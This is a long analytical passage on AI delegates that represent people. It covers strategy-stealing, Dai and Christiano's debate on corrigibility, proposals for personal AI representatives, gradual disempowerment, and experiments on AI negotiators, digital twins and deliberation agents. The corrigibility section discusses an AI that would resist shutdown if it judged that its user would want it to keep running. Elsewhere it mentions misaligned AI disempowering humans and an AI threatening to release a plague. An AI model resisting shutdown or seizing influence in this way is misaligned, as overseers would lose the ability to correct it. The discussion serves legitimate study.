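An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and the humans' AIs would have no equally frightening threat to make in return. Machines also depend on fragile infrastructure, though, so the advantage might sometimes go the other way. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover such threats, because it assumes a prize of fixed size. Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. If the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the majority can't copy the threat, because it has far more to lose.

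Delegation makes each principal a target in another way. If a delegate pursues whatever Paul wants, a rival can defeat it by changing what Paul wants. At s = 1,000, a rival would have eleven subjective months each night to prepare the message Paul reads at breakfast. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only under tightly controlled conditions, but then he would lose the conversations that help him work out what he wants. He could also fix his delegate's mandate in advance and forbid changes, but that would keep out honest arguments as well as manipulative ones.

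Even if nobody attacks a particular principal, some ideas may be easier to persuade people of than others. Christiano's example is an ideology of maximising the complexity of the universe, which might be easier to argue people into than their own subtler values. Its supporters could grow in number through persuasion, and people with harder-to-explain values couldn't do the same. He considers this problem more important than fragility because it can happen before anyone builds very powerful AI.

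### Caring about other things

People spend most of what they have on living. If humans control 99% of resources and invest a tenth of that in long-run influence, while the AI invests all of its 1%, the AI holds about 9% of the total invested. Christiano expects this to be mainly a one-time loss and suggests the majority could recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers.

Moral scruples are harder to deal with because they affect how people compete. Carlsmith points out that a rival may be willing to lie and steal when good agents aren't, or to use methods that involve a lot of suffering. In a comment on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Dai suggested that an AI might deliberately choose cruel methods because people couldn't bring themselves to copy them. Christiano replied that it wasn't clear whether this was possible.

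Carlsmith's most worrying case is a "locust-like" value system, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A paperclip maximiser needs to save some resources for paperclips, so it and a group of humans would both prefer to avoid a wasteful race. Locusts would enjoy the race. They would burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster, and no treaty could offer them anything better. Carlsmith considers stopping such agents from arising or growing powerful, but warns that this could require frightening amounts of central control.

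Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point. He adds that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it. This ability matters a great deal to the case for delegates, because most of the ways the assumption fails favour the unaligned side. If people could only copy, 99% of resources would probably give them less than 99% of the future. Keeping their share may depend on whether their delegates can act together, which Taylor's proof didn't require.

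### Does an obedient delegate lose?

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Dai objected that a delegate can't be both obedient and competitive. Christiano wants AIs to be corrigible, which means willing to let their users correct, change or stop them. Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes must also respect the user's mistakes, so it will do worse than an AI that optimises freely for long-term goals, especially if rivals exploit those mistakes. A user also can't tell a delegate to match a strategy that the user doesn't understand.

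Dai gives the example of a human playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human can see that the opponent is getting better positions, but that doesn't help them find better moves. They could only compete by handing every decision to their own AI, which would play directly to win, whatever they think of its moves.

Christiano replied that he meant a wish like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", or simply a request for flexible influence, rather than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". An AI could use all its skill to carry out such a wish. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that the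 narrow examples described methods for one step in training, while the AI that people would actually use would know as much as its rivals about which resources were worth having.

Christiano's fuller answer was that corrigibility concerns short-term preferences on reflection, meaning the preferences about the near future that a person would have after thinking properly. These may differ from what the person says when asked. Another commenter wondered whether an AI that attended only to the short term would conclude that people want junk food. Christiano said it wouldn't, because people judge even the near future partly by what it leads to. Similarly, someone who can't tell whether they are in control of a situation can still want to be, and an AI can act on that wish.

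This answers the chess example, since a player who wants to win would, on reflection, want their AI to choose the moves. But it creates the problem Dai raised next. An AI that follows reflective preferences would resist being switched off if it believed the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, whereas an AI that is corrigible in the original sense would shut down.

Christiano agreed that the two ideas are different. He said an AI's designers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even against the user's reflective preferences, to guard against error. He also agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and that this is the most likely point of failure.

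The exchange settles less than either side wanted, but it shows that some forms of obedience put a delegate at a greater disadvantage than others. Dai's objection is strong against delegates that must get approval for each move, because they will lose to delegates that needn't, and the disadvantage of waiting for a human grows with s. The objection is much weaker against delegates that choose their own moves but always stop when told to, since they give up very little as long as their principals rarely tell them to stop.

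Obedience that relies on a switch is difficult for both parties. The principal has to know when to use the switch, even though they can't follow the politics. The delegate has to predict what the principal would want after reflection, which is the same guess it makes when it estimates how they would vote after following a debate for twenty years. Christiano's reply describes what a competitive and faithful delegate would do, but it doesn't give a way to check that a particular delegate is doing it.

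### A representative for every person

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt turned this line of thought into a policy proposal in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. The "intelligence curse" is a related worry that the powerful will stop looking after people whose work they no longer need.

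Greenblatt proposes that every human should have a competitive, aligned AI representative, and should get it before losing power. It would advise the person and also pursue their interests directly, under their direction. For example, it would:

- invest their wealth as well as other actors invest theirs;
- warn them if a company was slipping out of its shareholders' control, or if voters were about to lose control of a democracy;
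- point out when they seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards, or might change their mind on reflection, unless they asked it not to.

Greenblatt writes that this "would resolve most of these concerns", because people could "strategy steal effectively". A person wouldn't need to be a good investor or understand constitutional law to keep their position, since their representative would be as good at both as anybody else's. The representatives could also study the harder questions of how to keep whole societies under human control, and many people could pool money to fund this research.

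Greenblatt wrote the post in about an hour and a half, and says he isn't recommending these measures against the risks he considers most important. He thinks misaligned AI is quite likely to disempower all humans, in which case the representatives would be part of the problem. He is also unsure whether good representatives could arrive before much of the disempowerment has happened.

That timing matters because strategy-stealing preserves the share a person already has. A commenter asked what a representative could do for a menial worker whom robots outperform and who has nothing left to bargain with. By then, it may not be able to do much. While the worker still has wages and a vote that others need, a representative could help them trade some of that for lasting protection, such as a legal claim on future wealth. This is why Greenblatt wants people to negotiate while they still have power.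 Other critics objected that states and firms would have representatives too, and probably stronger ones.

### Opening up the models

People can't have loyal representatives if a few AI companies decide whom every model serves. Greenblatt's remedy is mandatory interoperability for alignment and fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves.) A law or an industry norm would require AI companies to let outsiders customise their models and try to align them differently. It would work roughly as follows:

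1. A company trains a model and keeps control of its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, or deposits them with secure third parties.
2. Outside firms get enough access to retrain the whole model, set their own training objectives and add tools that read its internal activity. Writing instructions for it would not be enough.
3. Independent inspectors check that the company hasn't tampered with this access or left out something that alignment work needs. If third parties hold the weights, they provide the access themselves.
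4. The outside firms compete to offer the version that is most faithful to its user, and the original company is paid for the use of its model.

Greenblatt compares this to rules that make telecoms companies separate their networks from the services that run on them. He hopes it would spread power as open-source release does, without giving everyone the model weights. Access would still need safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. To prevent companies from using these safeguards as a means of control, the rules would have them sell access like a commodity, under terms that didn't let them ban customers at will.

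Interoperability would help most with divided loyalties. If several firms could retrain the same model, a customer could choose one that had no side deal like the one that cost Riedl and Desai's shopper $25. A firm could also try to train out the political defaults that drew trustee votes towards the models' own opinions in Fulay and colleagues' experiments. But customers would need to be able to tell which firm had succeeded, and outsiders would have reason to corrupt a firm that retrains delegates for millions of people.

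Access to a model also doesn't help if the best models aren't available. One commenter argued that AI companies gain power from their profits and from having more advanced AI than the public, and that fine-tuning access doesn't address either. Another replied that competition among the retraining firms might at least reduce the profits. Greenblatt suggests that companies address the capability gap by releasing models more often.

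By late 2026, equal access to the strongest models had become harder to ask for. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that many staff doubted whether anybody could release them safely. If those doubts are right, releasing the models could endanger the people the release was meant to empower. But if only the companies use them, everyone else's delegates will be weaker than theirs.

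The closest existing rule covers phones. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open Android to competing AI assistants. Users will be able to call up the assistant they prefer by voice and have it act for them inside apps. Google objected that giving outside software deep access would be a security disaster. It has until July 2027 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*. The order does not, however, give anyone the right to retrain the model behind an assistant.

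## What happens when some delegates are stronger or better organised?

Even if developers solve alignment and every person has a completely loyal delegate, people could still lose ground, because the companies and governments they deal with would have loyal delegates too.

In a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and their co-authors argued that people could lose power even if no AI sought it, because machines would become the more competitive choice for almost everything people do, including making decisions. Duvenaud defended the same thesis in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, who said in his introduction that people would lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told". Kulveit and his co-authors do recommend AI delegates as faithful advocates that can keep up with the competition, but they don't expect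 delegates to be enough.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the argument for gradual disempowerment most convincing where it relies on misaligned AI or ends with power concentrated among a few humans. If every delegate is loyal, misalignment is no longer a concern, but some principals could still gain at the expense of the rest.

### Delegates for companies and states

Kulveit thinks the winners would be organisations. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues as follows:

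1. People are not the only agents in the world. As an illustration, Kulveit divides the present distribution of agency into 60% for individual humans, 20% for corporations and 20% for states.
2. If people get AIs aligned with them, corporations and states will get their own. It would be strange to expect a loyal AI for yourself but none for the US government.
3. The organisations' AIs will be stronger. Every citizen might get some guaranteed minimum, but anyone who pays for more computation can have a more powerful delegate.
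4. Even if all delegates were equally strong, a corporation could run many of them, and they would share information and follow one plan. Delegates for separate people have separate goals and may fail to work together.

Large companies can already hire better lawyers than most people can. Kulveit replies that those lawyers are still human, which limits how far a company can outthink a person who sues it. That limit disappears when companies can buy more thought from AI.

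Organisations also have more to gain than individuals from the move to software, so Kulveit bets that it is "easier to upload Google, than to upload you". A corporation now has to make decisions by passing messages between employees, which loses information and causes delays, whereas a brain is already good at running one person.

In an invented example, influence is proportional to agency multiplied by the effectiveness of one's delegates, and humans start with a 60% share. If organisations' delegates were twice as effective as people's, the human share would fall to 43%. If they were five times as effective, it would fall to 23%. Some humans would share in the gains because they own companies, but ownership is much less equal than voting. Owners might also find it hard to steer a company that does most of its thinking in software.

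The fourth step also limits what people can conclude from Taylor's theorem, which assumes that each group of humans is as well organised internally as its rival. If eight billion people equally shared Kulveit's 60% of the world's agency, a company with 0.1% would have as much as 13 million of them combined. The theorem would protect those 13 million only if their delegates could act together as a single company does.

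Kulveit says nobody has a good theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the deals agents reach. His research group tried to study the question by having AIs bargain with each other, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. Other researchers have since run similar experiments.

### What people lose when their agent is weaker

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. They collected retail prices for 100 real products and used GPT-4o to estimate the wholesale costs. They gave the seller's agent both figures, and the buyer's agent the retail price and its own budget. Nine models played both roles against one another and against themselves. The trials used 50 of the products and five budgets for each, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

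To measure the effect of being outmatched, the researchers paired DeepSeek-R1, one of the better bargainers, with three weaker models. They compared the results with those of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself, using 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Weaker model | As buyer, paid | As seller, received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 2% more | 14% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 2% more | 8% less |
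| Qwen2.5-14B | about 1% more | 7% less |

The percentages are of the sale price, so a seller with thin margins would lose a much larger share of its profit. Some of the weaker agents also made basic mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget about 12% of the time. Several models told the seller their budget, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary, and then accepted more than the list price. A political delegate that revealed the minimum its principal would accept would do similar damage, even if it was loyal.

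Most of those models were already dated when the study appeared. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested newer ones with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each of them got an agent and a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting anybody. (One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.)

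Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per participant. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

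The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Participants saw their results from all four runs before they learned how the runs differed. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

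Perhaps some of them did notice and didn't care about a few dollars. But they had four outcomes to compare, while a principal whose only delegate has just negotiated a pension law would have nothing to compare the result with.

A more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. Between models from the same company, though, the stronger one tended to get a larger share of the gains. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%.

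This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' flagship models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. Capability protected more dependably against terrible deals. The weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the flagships.

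Patience had the biggest influence on who got what in Liang and Xu's experiment. They told the agents how patient each side was, and this accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design could explain. A poor principal can tell a delegate to be patient as easily as a rich one can. But both agents in the experiment knew for certain how patient each side was, whereas in a real negotiation, someone about to lose their home can't expect the other side to believe that they are happy to wait.

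The experiments give Kulveit's third step some support. Weaker agents lose their users money, though usually only modest amounts when both agents are competent. At high speed, modest losses could add up. If a delegate lost 2% of its principal's position in each major renegotiation, the principal would have lost half of it after 35 renegotiations. With one renegotiation per subjective year and s = 1,000, that would take about 13 days.

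None of these experiments covers Kulveit's worst case, in which one person's delegate faces thousands of agents following a single plan. The bargainers could also reject a bad offer, while citizens usually can't opt out of a law.

### Too late, and with nothing to trade

People also need their delegates before they lose their power. In the comments on *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, where Greenblatt proposed a representative for everybody, a sceptical commenter argued that as long as results depend on the user's skill with AI, corporate legal teams and government departments will get more out of it, because they work on these fights full time. By the time AI is so good that the user's skill doesn't matter, the commenter added, it will also have replaced most workers, who will already have lost their power.

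The evidence on this is mixed. In Anthropic's market, people who asked for aggressive bargaining got no measurable benefit from it after the researchers adjusted for their higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered much more. This suggests that an unskilled user can get good results from a strong agent without working on it full-time. But Liang and Xu found that the best patience setting varied with the model and its role, so an organisation with the resources to test settings would have an advantage. Skill would probably matter more in negotiating a constitution than in selling a second-hand bike.

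The commenter also objected that everyone in power would see the system that supplies the delegates as a threat and try to take it over. People without incomes can't pay for computation, so a central system would have to pay for their delegates and train each one to be loyal to its user. A government might ask for something that sounds reasonable, such as delegates that put loyalty to the law first, and then rewrite the law.

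Another commenter replied that the powerful are not a single group. Different factions would have strong models and want different rules, so some would defend the system while others tried to corrupt it. The commenter still expected middlemen to take a cut of anything the system handed out. Divided elites are most useful to the public when they need its support, and they need it as long as elections decide who governs.

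The sceptic questioned what AI delegates could do for workers with nothing left to bargain with. This objection is strong if delegates arrive after people have lost their power. It is weaker now, because most adults in democracies can vote and many have savings, a pension or a home, but it still applies fully to people who have neither a vote nor any property.

Kulveit accepts that delegates help "on the margin". Without them, companies and states would still have AI representation and individuals would have none.

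### Equal allowances

Governments could try to give everyone an equally strong delegate. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that would need attention: whether people have an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. The paper also discusses "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen is owed a sufficiently good agent as a matter of justice. A government could provide a public agent or subsidise private ones.

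A guaranteed minimum wouldn't stop anyone from buying more. To prevent that, governments would have to cap the power of agents or redistribute computing capacity. Sharp and colleagues warn that caps could hold back innovation, while redistribution could take computation away from projects that greatly benefit society. A single state provider could also weaken competition and leave people dependent on it.

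A narrower rule, requiring all delegates to run at the same speed during parliament's sessions, might achieve a good deal with fewer drawbacks. Extra computation can make a delegate faster or allow more copies of it, but extra copies are of limited use in talks where each offer has to respond to the last. Sharp and colleagues also cite research in which adding very similar agents brought sharply diminishing returns. Companies could still run their delegates faster between sessions, so the rule would work best if the breaks were short.

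*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses another remedy: credentials that would let people's agents deal only with agents of similar ability. This could work in a market, where a buyer can find another seller, but a citizen can't choose a different tax authority. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing inequalities. Online platforms already have enormous power over their users, and personal agents might reduce it.

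### Coalitions and treaty bots

People with weak delegates could combine them. Ten thousand tenants might pool their computing allowances and run one excellent negotiator against a large landlord, but they would first have to agree on what it should ask for. Companies find this easier. As Bostrom and Shulman explain, if an AI has a goal that doesn't depend on who holds it, such as increasing a particular company's profits, every copy works toward the same outcome. Identical models that each had the goal "serve my own principal" would work toward different outcomes as soon as they represented different tenants.

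Delegates might still build coalitions more easily than people do, since they could compare thousands of principals' demands and look for a package that most would accept. But Bostrom and Shulman note that easier cooperation could also help companies form cartels and then resist the wider cooperation needed to regulate them. It could also deepen polarisation by making members of rival factions more committed. One commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that giving everyone a representative loyal only to them would create coordination problems serious enough to lead to war.

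A coalition also has to stay together when the landlord offers a few hundred tenants a private deal to leave. A treaty bot could help by enforcing terms that are hard to write into a legal contract because they depend on judgement, such as a promise not to accept side deals that hurt the other members.

First, the parties have to trust the bot. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways for parties who distrust each other to manage this:

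- They build the bot together and make it transparent enough for both to understand. This fails if one of them can insert a vulnerability or hidden function that the other can't detect.
- The less sophisticated party builds the bot, and the more sophisticated one inspects it and decides whether to accept it. This reduces the danger of hidden functions, but fails if the weaker party can't build a capable enough bot. For many treaties it would need to be at least as intelligent as a human.

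So a large gap between the parties could defeat both methods. Tenants might be able to hire good engineers as a coalition, but not individually. People might also rely on trusted experts to inspect the bot, as they do with bridges and medicines.

Bostrom and Shulman expect organisations to find enforcement bots easier to use internally, where they can rely on factors such as trust in the bots' developers. A company could therefore hold its own departments to an agreement before its customers could safely sign one with it, which would add to the advantage in Kulveit's fourth step.

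Treaty bots are also better at enforcing deals than at helping parties reach them. Bostrom and Shulman point out that some negotiations fail because one side hopes to gain by threatening to refuse, and better enforcement doesn't necessarily remove that temptation. Once a deal exists, a treaty bot might preserve it permanently, whether the deal protects a minority or a tyrant. If a worker's delegate signs only after employers have stopped needing labour, the bot could make the worker's poverty permanent.

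### A state that serves its citizens

Kulveit concludes that people can't rely on personal AIs alone and need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". Such a state could guarantee computing allowances, limit the speed of delegates in parliament and break up cartels. This puts a lot of trust in an institution that Kulveit also counts among the individual's competitors. The commenter who expected governments to capture the supply of delegates would presumably expect them to capture this institution too, and Kulveit's short essay includes no way to prevent that.

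Elections are one safeguard, because every vote counts the same, whereas a cleverer delegate can get more for its principal in a negotiation. People with weak delegates would therefore do better if society settled more questions by equal vote and fewer by bargaining. But their delegates would still be open to persuasion. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined being represented by GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a stronger model, and expected the representative to be convinced of whatever the government wanted.

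Equal voting also requires rules about who can vote. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either regulate their creation or change "one person, one vote". If votes belonged to the people represented rather than to their delegates, a company couldn't win an election by running another million copies of a delegate.

The government would also have to respect the result. Today a ruler who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers and police to go along with it. AI forces could remove that obstacle, so Bostrom and Shulman want such forces to exist only under the joint control of several parts of society, with active measures to prevent a coup.

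## How well do AI representatives speak for people today?

Equal votes and computing allowances do little to help a person whose delegate gets their views wrong. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens with AI representatives that work at ordinary speed.

### From software twins to political proxies

Proposals for software that acts for people in politics go back to at least 2005, according to Anthis and colleagues. The best-known version is "augmented democracy", which César Hidalgo, director of the Center for Collective Learning, came up with in January 2018 and presented in a TED talk. Each citizen would have a digital twin, a program that predicts how they would vote on every bill before parliament. Hidalgo explains in *Augmented Democracy* that the twin would learn from questionnaires, data such as the person's reading habits, and the person's corrections to its predictions.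 People would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch at any time.

Hidalgo thought citizens needed twins because earlier experiments in online direct democracy had attracted so few of them. Madrid let its residents decide how to spend €30 million, and only a few proposals ever received more than a few dozen votes. He concluded that what people lack is time and attention, not ways to communicate. He wanted the first systems to be unofficial, and he admitted that the technology wasn't ready. (He had three "personal robots" at home, an Alexa, a Jibo and a Nespresso machine, and the one that reliably did its job was the coffee machine.)

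Later proposals differ in how much the twin would decide. Under a Swiss plan described by Swissinfo, twins would vote in a non-binding first round of each referendum. The public would debate the results, and citizens would then vote, adjusting their twin's choice if they wished. Lavi proposes making the AI agent each citizen's actual political delegate.

In a 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Schneier and Sanders imagine millions of proxies debating in a single legislature. They also suggest that a proxy could learn when to consult its owner by guessing the owner's answer to a new question and then checking. After each mistake, the proxy would learn to ask more often, and the owner would see how far to trust it.

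### Predicting one person's choices

Hidalgo and two colleagues ran an early test of digital twins, which became a chapter of Jairo Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals in the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on half the volunteers' choices and on facts such as their age, education and political orientation. The models then predicted the other half's choices from those facts alone, so each twin was a guess based on the type of person the volunteer was.

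The best model, LLaMA-2, correctly predicted people's choices between proposals 77% of the time, and three others did so about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In most cases, the models were more accurate than assuming that people prefer whatever their own side's candidate proposes. They also correctly predicted 65–77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where that assumption doesn't help.

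At 77% accuracy, a delegate that cast 500 votes a year would get about 115 of them wrong. All six models also predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates. Today's models are far more capable, but better models don't help much if the delegate lacks the right information about the person.

The obvious remedy is to tell the twin more. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tried this with twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences, among other things. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and the researchers put the same questions to their twins. They measured accuracy as

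1 − (average gap between the twin's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. The correlation in the last column shows how well the twins' answers predicted which people would answer higher than others.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
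| A model that knows nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| A model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| A model with those facts and the person's other answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers barely improved accuracy. They raised the correlation, but it remained low. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller group of the same twins, which scored 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of each person's own answers.

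An earlier, more encouraging study built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and the twins predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own. Peng and colleagues point out that the study used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data. Interviews may also give a model more information than questionnaires do. But performance on unfamiliar questions matters more for a political delegate, and Peng and colleagues tested that more directly.

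### Opinions written while the user is away

Twins only answer questions, while the agents on the site Habermolt also take part in debates. When Low and colleagues analysed the site, it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

Most of the opinions compared came from agents acting autonomously, and a few came from agents whose users had chosen the debate and given an interview on its topic. The researchers converted each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how closely the lists from the same debate matched, with 1 being a perfect match.

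| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomously, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through an agent the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one debate, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is".

The agents' similar opinions could still be faithful, since their users may really have agreed. The interview group is also small, and people who ask to discuss a topic probably have more distinctive views on it. But 36 people are unlikely to have chosen the same opening words. The agents that users ran elsewhere probably relied on a wider range of models, and their opinions were just as alike. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the model's own views rather than the information the agents have about their users.

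Longer profiles didn't help, and agents that had them gave opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). This fits what Peng and colleagues found. A long profile may contain nothing about the topic under debate, while even a short interview on that topic contains relevant information.

The site's instructions may have made this worse. Agents were instructed to open with a clear claim, follow it with their strongest reason, avoid phrases such as "on the other hand", and admit when their notes gave no clear signal. Statements of two to four sentences written under those rules will sound somewhat alike, whoever writes them.

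### From opinions to a joint statement

Habermolt picks its winning statement by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. Statement A beats B if more agents rank A above B than the reverse. Sometimes these results form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each pair is then decided by the chains of victories that connect the two statements. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and the statement with the stronger chain ranks higher. When an agent proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next review it, so the winner can change without any user doing anything.

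Low and colleagues compared this procedure with nine alternatives in ten of the debates, using two AI models as judges. The site's procedure produced the statements that best represented the agents, but they were vague. The judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how ready they were to put into practice. A score of 2 means that a statement gives a direction without saying who should do what. Statements from a single AI that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

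It is less clear how much representation was lost by making the statements specific. One judge preferred the specific statements to a standard single-AI statement in 26% of comparisons, and the other preferred them in 87%. No users rated the statements, so their own preferences are unknown.

### Corrections that few users make

Of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or they may never have looked at them.

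The few users who complained to their agents often wanted weaker claims. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another changed "always" to "generally". This is roughly what one would expect, since the agents are instructed not to hedge. Other users wanted to add a second position that the agent had left out, and one couldn't understand what the agent had said in their name. Another objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the historical point but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up. These examples come from only 12 exchanges, about half of which followed an email pointing users to opinions that looked risky.

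Even a successful correction doesn't change earlier opinions that contain the same mistake, so the user has to find and fix each one by hand. The site also can't distinguish correcting a mistake from changing one's mind. If a user has changed their mind, an old opinion that was accurate at the time might reasonably stand.

Low and colleagues observe that the problem grows with use, because an agent that does more leaves its user more to correct. Habermolt agents had written about 15 opinions each, few enough that a determined user could reread them in an evening.

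### Which agents get their way

A delegate that states a person's views correctly may still have little effect on the outcome. Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied this using "pluralistic agents", AI representatives that deliberate about AI policy on behalf of individuals. The representatives first stood in for simulated people, in 1,000 debates over rules for swarms of AI agents. They agreed so readily that every debate ended at the earliest possible round.

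The researchers therefore gave the agents a budget to argue over. In each of 5,947 further debates, five agents divided it among four priorities, and a separate AI, the Policy Writer, turned the discussion into a final budget. In debates on privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

Let pᵢ be the percentage that a simulated person wanted for priority i, and qᵢ the percentage in the final budget. The measure of influence was

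similarity = 100 − ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + |p₃ − q₃| + |p₄ − q₄|).

If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or name the percentages their person wanted. Speaking later in each round also helped. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on any of the four other models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. Telling agents to argue more logically made no measurable difference.

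A second set of 6,000 debates, with only Google's Gemini models as representatives, gives an idea of the size of these effects:

| Change | Gain in similarity, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One point less cooperative, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.34 |
| Speaking one place later in each round | 0.44 |
| Naming the preferred percentages | 2.45 |
| Demanding exaggerated percentages | 2.12 |
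| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.28 |

These gains are large relative to the small benefit of having an agent at all. The final budgets were on average 75.0% similar to what each simulated person wanted, compared with 68.8% in debates where that person had no agent, a difference of about 6.2 points. If the effect of length is steady, an agent that writes 100 words per message gains 3.4 points over one that writes 5, which is more than half of that difference.

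Anyone can instruct their agent to talk more and concede less, which gives an advantage to the people who know to do it. If everyone does it, the advantage largely disappears because the total budget is fixed, and the debates get longer and ruder. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking allowance, but they haven't tested one.

Some of this may be due to the Policy Writer, which was the same Gemini model throughout. Another model might give less weight to long or late messages. Simulated people also may not persuade one another much. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared ordinary AI debates with a version in which the agents never saw each other's messages. In five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same average mix of opinions either way. But the results on influence don't depend on agents persuading each other, since an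 agent only has to influence the Policy Writer.

### Being represented and being there

Anthis and colleagues then recruited real people for a preregistered study, meaning that they published their hypotheses in advance. The 746 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, each went through three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on randomly chosen AI topics:

- In direct discussion, the participant debated in person.
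- With a pluralistic agent, an AI interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
- With a single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using four simulated interviews as well.

"Direct" here meant that the participant was the only human, alongside four AI agents playing other people and the AI that wrote the budget, so nobody in the study debated with another person. Participants were evenly split on how pluralistic agents would compare with a discussion among humans.

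On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the pluralistic agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The paper reports that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly. That figure matches the questionnaire participants filled in after each process, but the same calculation gives 58% for the direct comparison and only 40% for the ratings people gave during the process. On fairness, the agents closed 82% of the gap, and the rest could have been due to chance.

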